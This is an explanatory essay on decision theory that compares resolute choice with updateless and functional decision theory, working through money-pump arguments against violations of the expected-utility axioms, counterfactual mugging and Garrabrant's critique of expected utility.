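# Updateless decision theory as a formal version of resolute choice

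## Money pumps and the ways to choose over time

Resolute choice is a way of making a series of decisions over time. A resolute agent considers every plan available at the start, picks the one it judges best overall and keeps to it, even at a step where it would choose differently if that step were its only decision. The idea comes from philosophy and economics, and the philosopher Edward McClennen defended it in a 1990 book. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, come from research on artificial intelligence. Under both theories, an agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every observation it might make. Some writers hold that these theories make the idea of resolute choice exact.

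Interest in the connection between updateless decision theory and resolute choice comes from an older argument for the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The axioms are conditions on an agent's preferences, and the argument is that an agent who violates them will, in some possible series of trades, pay for something it could have kept for free. Such a series is called a money pump. It is an extreme case of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice seems to serve the agent well but the series serves it badly. A resolute agent that has planned to refuse every trade appears to avoid the loss. If it does, that would undermine the argument for the axioms.

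### Cyclic preferences and the standard pump

To prefer A to B is to find A more desirable, or more worthy of choice, than B. A and B are prospects, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. The description of each outcome covers everything the agent cares about.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so prefers the smaller amount in each case for the sake of health. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and likes three better. If A, B and C are one, two and three lumps, the drinker prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such cyclic preferences need not come from confusion. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, traces many cycles to comparisons along several dimensions at once. For example, one more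 person cutting across a lawn saves time and does no visible damage, so each extra crossing looks like an improvement, but after enough crossings the damage to the lawn outweighs the time saved.

The exploiter also needs a slightly worse version of something the agent already has. A souring of A, written A⁻, is certainly worse than A in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, such as A with a little less money. An agent that strictly prefers A to B should do so by some margin, however small, so it should still prefer A⁻ to B if the souring is slight enough. This answers the objection that the agent could avoid exploitation by never being willing to pay for anything.

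In the standard money pump, the agent starts with A. The exploiter offers to trade it C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ for B. The agent prefers each item offered to the one it holds. If it accepts all three trades, it ends up with A⁻, which is A minus the money it has paid.

Whether the agent accepts the offers depends on how it chooses over time. A myopic chooser treats each offer as if it were the last, so it accepts all three and loses money.

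A naive chooser looks further ahead. It compares the prospects of all the plans open to it (here A, B, C and A⁻), settles on one it finds acceptable and starts towards it, without asking whether it will later change course. It cannot pick the best option, because its preferences are cyclic and for each of the four there is another that it prefers. Gustafsson therefore supplies a weaker rule, which excludes an option if some rival beats it and also beats everything that it beats. This rule excludes A⁻, because A beats both A⁻ and B, the only option that A⁻ beats. The other three survive, so the naive chooser may aim for B and accept the first two trades. By the third offer, only B and A⁻ are left. A is no longer available to exclude A⁻, and the agent takes A⁻. A naive chooser that happened to aim for A would have avoided this loss.

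Some works, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), use "naive" and "myopic" for the same approach. Separating them is useful here because the naive chooser forms a good plan and still pays.

A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction, which means it predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them. At the third offer it would swap B for A⁻. So at the second offer, accepting means ending with A⁻, while refusing means keeping C. It prefers C to A, and presumably to A⁻ as well, so it would refuse. At the first offer, accepting therefore means ending with C, while refusing means keeping A. It accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and pays nothing.

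The standard money pump fails against a cyclic agent who has some foresight and knows the whole series of offers from the start. This is a serious defect, because a money pump is evidence against an agent's preferences only if the agent has that knowledge, since anyone can lose to an opponent who knows more. For a time many philosophers, including McClennen and Rabinowicz, thought this settled the matter. Then, in the autumn of 1997, Rabinowicz found a pump that foresight does not stop.

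### Pumps that work against foresight

Rabinowicz modified the pump by making the exploiter persistent. There are still three rounds, but if the agent refuses an offer, the exploiter repeats it in the next round. In the last round the agent will trade, because it prefers what is on offer and nothing comes afterwards. It foresees this in the second round, so it knows that accepting will lead to one more trade in total than refusing. Because its preferences are cyclic, it always prefers the result of one more trade, so it accepts. The same reasoning applies in the first round, so the agent trades all three times even though it knows where this leads.

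The Upfront Money Pump, which Gustafsson uses against cyclic preferences, is simpler still. The agent holds A and knows that it will get up to three offers to exchange A, first for A⁻, then for B, and then for C. Accepting any offer ends the series.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | What a sophisticated agent expects if it refuses | Sophisticated choice | Resolute choice, with a plan to refuse everything |
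|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A⁻ | B | accepts | refuses |
| Second | B | C | would accept | refuses |
| Third | C | A | would accept | refuses and keeps A |

The sophisticated agent reasons backward from the bottom row. At the third offer it would take C, which it prefers to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to C, so it would take B, which it prefers to C. Refusing the first offer would then lead to B, so it takes A⁻, which it prefers to B. It ends up paying for A, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

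The Upfront Money Pump avoids an objection that applies to Rabinowicz's persistent one. Backward induction often has an agent expect to choose rationally at points it could reach only by having chosen irrationally, and critics reasonably ask why it should expect this. In the Upfront Money Pump, the recommended choice ends the problem at once, and Gustafsson can argue by contradiction. Suppose the agent could reach the third offer without any irrational choice. It would take C there, and since it would foresee this, refusing B at the second offer would have been irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose the agent could reach the second offer without any irrational choice. Refusing B there must then be irrational, so it would accept B. Since it would foresee this, refusing A⁻ at the first offer would have been irrational, which is again a contradiction. A rational agent must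 therefore accept A⁻ at the first offer. If small additions of money leave the cycle intact, a longer series of the same design makes the agent pay over $1,000,000.

Taking A⁻ is sensible for an agent that expects to end up with B otherwise, but Gustafsson argues that the preferences that put it in this position are irrational. He adds a bridging principle, which says that if a combination of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation. On this principle, the preferences are irrational even if nobody is likely to meet such an exploiter.

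A resolute agent can plan to refuse all three offers and carry out that plan. At the third offer, its stand-alone preference, the one it would act on if this were the only choice it ever faced, is for C over A. It still refuses, and keeps A without paying.

Resolute choice differs from removing one's own options in advance. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses knows that the sirens' song will make him want to stay on their island, so he has the crew bind him to the mast. That is sophisticated choice, because he predicts what he would do later and accepts discomfort and humiliation to remove the option. The entry on decision theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the advice of resolute choice does not apply to his case, because the song changes his attitudes. In the money pumps, the agent's stand-alone preferences stay the same throughout, and the resolute agent remains able to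 accept or refuse each offer.

### The four axioms

Cyclic preferences are only one way to violate expected utility theory. According to that theory, there is a function u that assigns a number to each final outcome o, such that the agent finds prospect X at least as good as prospect Y exactly when

$$\sum_o p_X(o)\,u(o) \;\geq\; \sum_o p_Y(o)\,u(o),$$

where p_X(o) is the probability of o in X. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that preferences have this form if they satisfy four axioms. Preferences that satisfy all four are coherent in the sense used from here on.

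Completeness is the condition that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange may violate it. The sign of a violation is that they still do not prefer the orange when choosing the apple means losing a penny. If they had been indifferent, the loss of a penny would have made them prefer the orange.

Transitivity requires that if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it also finds X at least as good as Z. The coffee drinker's cycle violates this. So does the milder pattern of a person who cares only about taste and is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one.

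Independence requires that mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which of the two the agent prefers. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Mixing each option in the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing produces the second pair, so these preferences violate independence. They are quite common, because people do not want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have a sure million, but they choose the bigger prize when both options carry that risk.

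Continuity rules out infinitely strong preferences. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z with a high enough chance of X must be better than Y, and some gamble with a high enough chance of Z must be worse than Y. A person violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one but would not accept any chance of sudden death, however small, to get the second. Gustafsson has money pumps against agents who violate any of the other three axioms. For continuity he has only a weaker scheme, in which the exploiter collects a fixed fee in return for an arbitrarily small chance of having to hand anything over.

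The drawback of resoluteness is clearest in the money pump against preferences that violate independence. In Gustafsson's scheme, applied to the lotteries just described, the agent holds a ticket that has a two-in-three chance of becoming an even gamble for $3 million and is otherwise worthless. Before the draw, the exploiter offers to go away for a small fee. If the agent declines and the ticket becomes the gamble, the exploiter will offer to swap it for a certain $1 million.

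A sophisticated agent knows that it would take the swap, so declining to pay the fee would give it a two-in-three chance of $1 million. It prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million, even after subtracting the small fee, so it pays. However the draw and the gamble turn out, it ends up poorer by exactly the fee than if it had refused both offers. The online essay *On The Independence Axiom*, which defends preferences that violate the axiom, says that sophisticated choice is immune to money pumps. This case is a counterexample, at least where the exploiter can ask for the money first.

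The resolute agent pays no fee. If the ticket wins, the agent turns down a guaranteed million for a gamble that pays nothing half the time, even though it would prefer the million if offered that choice on its own.

### Separability and Hammond's result

Every step of the backward induction above assumed separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach from that point. A sophisticated agent at the third offer of the Upfront Money Pump compares C with A and ignores the offers it has already refused. An agent deciding whether to swap its gamble for a million ignores that the ticket might have been worthless. The resolute agent violates separability in both cases, because its later choices depend on a plan it chose by looking at the whole tree, including branches that are now closed.

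In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond gave the theorem that makes separability so important. In the simplified form later writers use, an agent that keeps to its plans and respects separability must satisfy independence.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B when that is its only choice, and it now faces a lottery in which it gets to choose between A and B with probability p and otherwise receives C. If it reaches the choice, C is no longer possible, so separability requires it to ignore C and take A. If it also keeps to its plans, the plan it judged best before the lottery must have been the one ending in A. Before the lottery, the two plans were a mixture of A with C and a mixture of B with C. The agent therefore prefers the first mixture to the second whatever C is, as independence requires.

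This argument has a third premise, that the agent judges a plan only by its prospect and not by the shape of the tree that leads there. Hammond makes this his main premise and calls it "consequentialism", meaning that two decision trees offering the same consequences call for equivalent behaviour. The label can mislead, because *On The Independence Axiom* uses it for separability. McClennen, in the chapter *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), found that Hammond's approach closely parallels his own list of conditions, which states dynamic consistency (keeping to one's plans) and separability separately.

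Because the two are separate, an agent whose preferences violate independence can choose which to give up. A sophisticated agent keeps separability but cannot carry out the plan it would rank first, while a resolute agent carries out that plan by giving up separability. The theorem does not establish which choice is better. That depends on an argument about whether rationality requires separability.

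*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) extends the result beyond independence. It considers an agent that must never, in any finite decision tree, end up with a consequence it could have foreseen regretting. Hammond proves that an agent can meet this requirement if and only if its preferences are complete, transitive and independent, and also satisfy a version of the "sure-thing principle", a counterpart of independence for events without given probabilities.

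Hammond's argument for completeness is weaker than it looks. He infers preferences from choices, and in his framework at least one option in any pair is always acceptable. If both are, he counts the agent as indifferent. Grilo (2026) points out in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a plain-language guide to and discussion of the 1988 theorems, that an agent that finds two options incomparable and picks arbitrarily would be indistinguishable from an indifferent one. The theorem therefore settles much less about incomplete preferences than about preferences that violate independence.

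### McClennen's proposal

Resolute choice entered this debate as a reply to arguments like Hammond's. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) reconstructed the case for transitivity and independence as a derivation from several individually plausible conditions on choice over time. He then argued that these conditions can conflict, and that weakening them to remove the conflict leaves expected utility theory without its usual foundations. His targets were defenses of the axioms that appeal to exploitation. The dissertation *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?* identifies two hidden premises he questioned in them: separability and "plan reduction".

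McClennen also used the exploitation argument against sophisticated choice. In the chapter *The feasibility of resolute choice*, he describes an entrepreneur who offers to act as the agent's representative for a modest fee. A sophisticated agent will sometimes accept, although it would do better, whatever happens, by acting for itself and saving the fee. An agent that can coordinate with its later self doesn't need to pay anyone. On this view, the fee in the pumps above counts against sophisticated choice as much as against the preferences.

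According to Rabinowicz, McClennen holds that such an agent can resist C at the third offer because adopting the plan changes its later evaluations, so that when the offer comes it regards the planned option as the one worth choosing. Rabinowicz accepts that this can be a real series of decisions rather than a single binding act at the start, because the agent could deviate at each step. Critics of resolute choice object most strongly to the claim that it is rational not to deviate.

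McClennen also assumed that any set of options contains at least one that is worthy of choice. This assumption is harmless for preferences that violate only independence, because the agent can still rank any finite list of plans and follow the best one. But an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no best option among the three. Rabinowicz calls such a cycle benign if the agent can still make a justified choice from the whole set, and vicious if it cannot. A resolute agent with a vicious cycle has no plan to keep, because it cannot justify choosing one.

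## How updateless and functional decision theory choose a policy

A resolute agent has to compare whole plans and then follow the one it picked. Updateless decision theory turns both steps into an explicit procedure, although it came from work on different problems. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, to try to avoid paradoxes in older decision theories. Many of these paradoxes involve an agent whose choices others can predict. Dai's examples use agents with coherent preferences, but the procedure extends to agents with incoherent ones if another rule replaces expected utility.

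### A program that chooses its own output

Dai asks the reader to imagine being S, the program that makes an AI's decisions. Its input X is a string containing all its memories and sensor readings, and its output is a string Y. The world is also a program, and it runs S as one of its parts. Since S is a fixed function, if it returns Y on input X, it does so wherever anything runs it on X, including inside another agent's simulation. The agent predicts what a choice would lead to by working out how the rest of the world program would run if S returned Y on X.

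The agent may not know which program its world is, so Dai gives it a list of candidates P₁, P₂ and so on. It has a utility function U, which assigns a number to each combination of histories E = ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, with one history for each candidate. For every possible output Y, a "mathematical intuition", whose workings Dai leaves open, estimates the probability P_Y(E) of each combination. The agent returns the output with the highest value of

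$$\sum_E P_Y(E)\,U(E).$$

This calculation does not discard the worlds that X has ruled out. When an ordinary agent sees a coin land tails, it sets the probability of heads to zero and rescales the other probabilities. Dai's agent ignores a world only if its own output makes no difference there.

In everyday problems, an updateless agent gives the same answers as one that updates. Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states how likely the next ball is to be red and gets a logarithmic score for the answer. The updateless agent picks the set of answers with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could be drawn. The best answer is always the share of red balls among those left, so it is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. An agent that updated on each draw would give the same answers.

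The reason is that the value of a policy f often splits into a sum over observations,

$$\sum_x P(x)\;\mathbb{E}\big[U \mid x, f(x)\big],$$

where P(x) is the original probability of observing x, and the other factor is the expected utility of doing f(x) after observing x. The agent can maximise each term separately, and multiplying by P(x) doesn't change which action is best. The split fails if the action planned for x affects worlds where the agent never observes x, for instance because somebody has predicted it. It also fails if the agent's preferences violate independence, because then the value of what happens after x depends on what would have happened otherwise.

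### Two copies that must act differently

Dai's original formula picks an output only for the input the agent has received. Dai had assumed that choosing outputs one at a time would produce the best overall policy, but he found a counterexample and repaired the formula in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010). In the counterexample, one copy of an agent learns that it is number 1 and the other learns that it is number 2. Without communicating, each picks option A or option B, and they win a prize only if they pick differently.

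Copy 1 considers what would happen if S returned A on input "1". That depends on what S returns on input "2", which the agent can only estimate. The problem is symmetrical, so A and B tie. If the program breaks ties by taking the first option on the list, both copies take A and win nothing. The agent would succeed if its mathematical intuition happened to include the belief that copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B, but the procedure doesn't supply that belief.

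The problem also arises without ties. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but receives nothing if it would have chosen differently after the other result. If it expects that it would have taken $10 after the other result, then under the original formula it takes $10 now. The same expectation after the other result leads it to take $10 there too, so it gets $10 when it could have had $20.

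The repaired version, UDT1.1, chooses the whole policy before it looks at the input. Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E), \qquad f^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{f \in I} EU(f).$$

Here I is the set of mappings from inputs to outputs that the agent might be implementing, and f is one of them. M(f, E) is the probability, by the agent's original beliefs, that the candidate worlds would have the histories E if the agent implemented f. The procedure has four steps:

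1. List every mapping f.
2. Score each one with EU(f), using the original beliefs.
3. Pick the mapping f* with the highest score.
4. Read the actual input X and return f*(X).

The two copies have four possible mappings from numbers to options, and the two that assign different options to 1 and 2 do best. Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie in the same way. If they choose "A for number 1, B for number 2", each takes the option assigned to its own number and they win the prize. In the coin example, taking $20 after either result does better than the other three mappings.

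A comment under Dai's original post illustrates this with a designer who has unlimited time and fills in a table with the best output for every input the agent might receive. The agent then returns the entry for the input it gets. The table is an idealisation, since even ten observations with two possible actions each allow 1,024 policies. The formula defines the best policy but doesn't give a practical way to find it.

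### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example of updateless choice comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which predates UDT. Omega, an honest being that can reliably predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after tails.

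| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When the coin has landed tails and Omega asks for the money, paying costs the agent $100 and brings nothing in return, because Omega would have paid out the $10,000 only on heads. Nesov also stipulates that the agent first hears of the game after the toss and will never meet Omega again, so it had no chance to bind itself in advance and has no reputation to protect. An agent that updates on the coin refuses, while an agent following UDT pays because it still scores its policies by the probabilities it had before the toss.

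Paying is still the better policy in advance if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly, as long as its probability q of predicting correctly is above 0.505. The paying policy is worth 5,000q − 50 dollars, and the refusing policy is worth 5,000(1 − q) dollars.

Nesov admits that paying seems absurd at the moment of the request, and ends by asking readers whether it counts as winning. A symmetrical version makes a better case for policy choice. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would have handed over $100 after the other result. An agent that counts only the world it is in refuses after either result and gets nothing, while one that follows the best policy gets $9,900 for certain. So updating can make an agent certain to end up poorer, even if its preferences are coherent. The symmetrical version doesn't settle Nesov's original case, where the agent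 that pays after tails never gets anything back.

The best policy also depends on which situations the agent originally thought likely. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent initially assigns probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega, paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and refusing is worth 10,000p dollars. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33 percent. An agent that has just met Omega knows that No-mega isn't there, but an updateless agent still chooses its policy using its original probabilities.

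### What functional decision theory adds

Comparing policies requires an account of what would happen if the agent followed a policy that it will not in fact follow. Dai left this to the mathematical intuition. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) try to fill this gap. Their agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. When it imagines a different output, it also imagines changes in everything else that depends on that function, such as an accurate prediction of what the agent will do.

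One example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a psychological twin who reasons exactly as it does. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory (CDT), which counts only what an act would cause, recommends defecting because that adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. An agent following FDT reasons that its own decision function determines both choices, so it considers only joint cooperation and joint defection, and it cooperates.

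Yudkowsky and Soares write the two theories as

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathtt{do}(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x\big)$$

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathtt{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big).$$

P is the agent's beliefs, x its observation, a an action and V the utility of the outcome. G is a graph of what depends on what, which in FDT includes dependence on the outputs of mathematical functions. The operator "do" sets a variable to a value and changes only what depends on that variable. The underlined expression is a variable in the agent's model that represents the output of its own decision function on that input.

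CDT conditions on the observation, through the term OBS = x, but FDT doesn't. In the second formula, x only determines which output the agent imagines changing, such as the output for a full box rather than the one for an empty box.

Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation for the transparent version of Newcomb's problem is updateless, although their formula appears to condition on what the agent sees. In this problem, an agent sees two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 99 percent of the time, expected the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Otherwise, box B is empty. The formula for an agent who sees a full box contains the term "OBS = full", but this term doesn't affect the calculation. An agent that conditioned on it would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes. The calculation for one-boxing instead gives a weight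 of 1 percent to the case where box B is empty, which conditioning would have excluded. Assuming that the agent would take both boxes if it saw B empty, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,010 and two-boxing has an expected value of $11,000.

The printed formula chooses a single action, as Dai's first version did, so taken literally it would have the same difficulty with copies that need to act differently. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses among policies. The formula also takes the graph G as given, and they call working out such graphs from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that this leaves the central step unexplained, because they give no method for computing probabilities on the supposition that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have.

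How much this gap matters for money pumps depends on which part of UDT the argument needs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) separates two ideas in UDT: choosing a policy before updating, and imagining a different output of the algorithm instead of a different physical act. In its blackmail example, a researcher who has an AI system's source code can release a virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the system would pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying. A version of CDT that chooses policies refuses, so the researcher never releases the virus. But if the researcher makes the prediction from an old copy of the system's code, even this version pays, because it treats the copy's behaviour as beyond its control. Refusing then requires the second idea, which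 treats the system and the copy as computing the same function.

In the money pumps for cyclic preferences and for preferences that violate independence, the exploiter's offers follow a fixed schedule and don't depend on a prediction, so the agent can read the consequences of each policy from the decision tree. Choosing a policy is enough to protect the agent, and the unsolved problem about mathematical suppositions doesn't arise.

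### The place of expected utility in UDT

In a March 2026 comment under *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai wrote that UDT was partly a result of earlier doubts about the independence axiom. Two months before proposing the theory, Dai had pointed out that the axiom fails for uncertainty about who or where one is within a world. Suppose someone copies an agent overnight, and the agent wants at least one copy to receive an effective vaccine but doesn't know which of two vaccines works. Which vaccine is better for one copy depends on which one the other gets, so the agent can't value the two outcomes separately and add them up. Nesov replied that the point extends to other kinds of uncertainty. Counterfactual mugging is an example, because what the agent would do after tails affects what it receives after heads.

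The agent in Nesov's example can pay Omega without violating the independence axiom, because it ranks two policies by expected utility and that ranking satisfies the axiom. But the agent gives up valuing each branch on its own, so it loses one common reason for accepting the axiom.

Dai's 2009 formalism also allows real violations of independence. Its utility function applies to combinations of histories, one for each candidate world, and need not be a weighted sum over worlds. Take the earlier example of someone who prefers a sure $1 million but tries for $3 million when neither prize is certain. Suppose there are six equally important candidate worlds. The agent adds up the millions it receives across the six, plus a bonus of 4 if it receives something in every world. The certain million then scores 6 + 4 = 10, and the even chance of $3 million scores 9. But a one-in-three chance of $3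 million scores 6, and a two-in-three chance of $1 million scores 4. A utility function of Dai's general kind can therefore produce preferences that violate independence over ordinary lotteries.

The formula still uses expected utility to handle uncertainty about mathematics, such as what a given world program would do if S returned Y. Dai called even this use a "temporary placeholder" and wrote in 2026 that, as far as Dai knew, the problem was still open. Scott Garrabrant has argued that updateless choice removes the case for expected utility altogether. Soares and Fallenstein assume coherent preferences only for simplicity, and note that the problems they discuss arise however one encodes an agent's preferences.

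### A general form, and a proof that it stops money pumps

If policy choice doesn't depend on expected utility, one can put another rule in its place. Let Π be the finite set of policies available to an agent, and let L(π) be the prospect of policy π, calculated from the agent's original beliefs. Let C be any rule that selects one prospect from a finite set. The agent adopts a policy π* such that

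$$L(\pi^*) = C\big(\{L(\pi) : \pi \in \Pi\}\big),$$

and after observing x it does π*(x). Ordinary UDT is the case where C selects the prospect with the highest expected utility. If the agent's preferences violate only independence, C can select the prospect it ranks highest. If they are incomplete, C can select any prospect that no other available prospect beats. Cyclic preferences need something weaker, because every prospect in the set may lose to another.

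A souring of a prospect is the same prospect with a sure loss added. If C never selects a souring of another prospect in the set, no money pump that the agent has included in its planning can succeed against it.

To prove this, suppose a pump succeeds. The agent then pays for something it could have kept for free, so the prospect of the policy it carried out is a souring of the prospect of some other policy π′, such as refusing every offer. The agent carried out the policy it chose, π*, so L(π*) is a souring of L(π′). Because the agent foresaw the offers, π′ was in Π when it applied the rule. The rule therefore selected a souring of another available prospect, which contradicts the supposition that it never does.

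The proof doesn't assume completeness, transitivity or independence, so it applies to preferences that violate any of the three. In the Upfront Money Pump, the available prospects are A⁻, B, C and A. The rule can't select A⁻ when A is available, so the agent never pays. In the pump against independence, paying the fee is a souring of refusing both offers, so the rule excludes paying there too.

The guarantee prevents the agent from paying for what it already had, but doesn't ensure that it ends up with something it prefers to what it had. An agent with cyclic preferences that prefers A to B might hold A and choose a policy that leads to B. The guarantee also allows a known loss on a single branch. An agent that pays Omega after tails is certainly $100 poorer than if it had refused at that point, but the prospect of the paying policy includes the $10,000 after heads, so it isn't a souring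 of the prospect of refusing.

The argument rests on four assumptions. One is that the agent has a usable rule, meaning one that selects a policy from every set it might face. The agent can always avoid sourings, because any finite set of prospects contains at least one that is not a souring, or worse version, of another. Otherwise, one could go from each prospect to its better version until some prospect came up twice, and that prospect would have to be worse than itself. But several prospects may remain after sourings are excluded, and the agent still needs a way to choose one. This is easy for an agent that can rank its policies and hardest for one with cyclic preferences.

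The agent must also have foreseen the offers, since otherwise its list of policies may not include refusing them. The usual definition of a money pump assumes this. An agent that thinks a pump is possible but not certain needs a stronger rule, which also rejects any policy that does worse than another in some possible case and the same in all others. For example, if the agent expects to meet the exploiter with probability 1 percent, giving in makes it worse off in that case and no different in the rest. That isn't a souring, because the loss isn't certain, but the stronger rule rejects it. Even the stronger rule wouldn't protect an agent that gave the exploiter no probability.

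The agent needs a fixed prior because it must keep judging policies by the beliefs it started with. The naive chooser in the standard money pump, which lacks one, paid because it applied its rule afresh at the third offer. It would have stopped before paying if it had consulted the policy it had already chosen. A fixed prior also has drawbacks. In the discussion of No-mega, a reader objected that it seems plainly wrong to act on old probabilities when one has better ones.

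Finally, the agent has to follow its policy. UDT1.1 does this by construction, because it returns f*(X) without evaluating whether f*(X) is the best action given X. An agent that can evaluate this might have a reason to deviate. In a discussion of sequential choice, Schwarz distinguishes a plan that is rational to choose, if one could choose among whole plans, from a plan that is rational to implement, meaning that one could rationally follow it at each step. The proof assumes that the agent implements its policy at every step, but doesn't establish whether doing so is rational.

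## The view that policy choice makes expected utility unnecessary

If choosing a policy in advance protects an agent from money pumps, money pumps are no longer a reason to have the preferences that expected utility theory requires. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of AI agents, went further in a December 2022 comment on LessWrong, writing that "the concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake". His argument concerns preferences that violate independence but satisfy the other axioms.

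Garrabrant was answering Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which defends the axioms with money pumps. In one example, Yudkowsky tells the reader after a coin has landed, "you now think you have a 90% chance of getting $5 million". The agent must drop the possibility that the coin landed the other way to reach that figure, and Garrabrant thinks this step is the error.

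On his account, a reflectively stable agent would not take it. An agent is reflectively stable if, after examining its way of making decisions, it would choose to keep it. Counterfactual mugging shows why an agent that updates is unstable. Before Omega tosses the coin, such an agent can work out that it will refuse to pay after tails, and that this costs it $4,950 on average. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays.

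As far as Garrabrant knows, every argument for utility assumes that an agent stops caring about a possibility after observing that it didn't happen. The usual defence of independence does assume this, because it has the agent ignore C once C is no longer possible. Someone who rejects that reasoning when Omega asks for $100 can't simply rely on it to defend the axiom. Garrabrant finds it ironic that the community that produced updateless choice took utility very seriously and went on assuming the axiom.

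He doesn't offer a finished theory in its place, but he points out that UDT could use any complete ranking of prospects instead of expected utility.

### The independence money pump in numbers

This makes a difference in the money pump against independence. The agent described earlier prefers a sure $1 million but tries for $3 million when neither prize is certain. The six-world rule scores each of its prospects as the total millions across six equally likely worlds, plus a bonus of 4 if every world pays something.

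The agent's ticket wins in four of the six worlds. A winning ticket then becomes an even gamble, which pays $3 million in two of those four worlds. Before the draw, the exploiter offers to go away for $1,000. If the agent doesn't pay and the ticket wins, the exploiter offers $1 million in exchange for it.

| Policy | Ticket and gamble both win (2 worlds) | Ticket wins, gamble loses (2 worlds) | Ticket loses (2 worlds) | Score |
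|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | $2,999,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | 5.994 |
| Refuse, then swap | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | 4 |
| Refuse, then keep the gamble | $3,000,000 | $0 | $0 | 6 |

A sophisticated agent foresees that it would swap a winning ticket for the certain million. Refusing the fee therefore leads to a score of 4 and paying it to 5.994, so the agent pays $1,000 for a prospect it could have kept for free.

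The exploiter could charge far more. A fee of f million dollars reduces the score for paying to 6 − 6f, which is still above 4 for any fee below about $333,000.

An agent that chooses a policy compares all three rows and picks the last, so it pays nothing and turns down the million if the ticket wins.

This looks odd only to an agent that has updated. The certain million scores well because it earns a bonus for receiving something in every world. But when the agent chose its policy, no policy could earn that bonus, because the ticket might lose. An agent that still counts the two losing worlds therefore gives neither option the bonus. Comparing whole prospects, it ranks keeping the gamble above swapping both before and after the draw.

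This agent's choices can differ greatly from its stand-alone preferences. If it only ever had to choose between the gamble and a certain sum, it would accept any sum above about $833,000. When it holds a winning ticket, it accepts only sums above $1.5 million. Anyone who thinks that only the remaining possibilities matter will say that it turns down good offers between those two figures.

One reader of Garrabrant's comment objected that an agent that has made an observation can't affect the worlds where the observation went differently, so it seems crazy to let those worlds influence its choice. Garrabrant replied that in counterfactual mugging the agent can affect them. He agreed that it can't in Yudkowsky's coin example, but argued that the example depends on a step that people reject in other cases, so they should be open to agents that reject it here too.

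This reply leaves the defender of independence with the narrower principle of ignoring possibilities that one's choice can't affect. An agent following it can still pay Omega, because being disposed to pay after tails earns the $10,000 after heads. But it would swap a winning ticket for the million, because nothing it does after the draw changes what happens in the worlds where the ticket lost.

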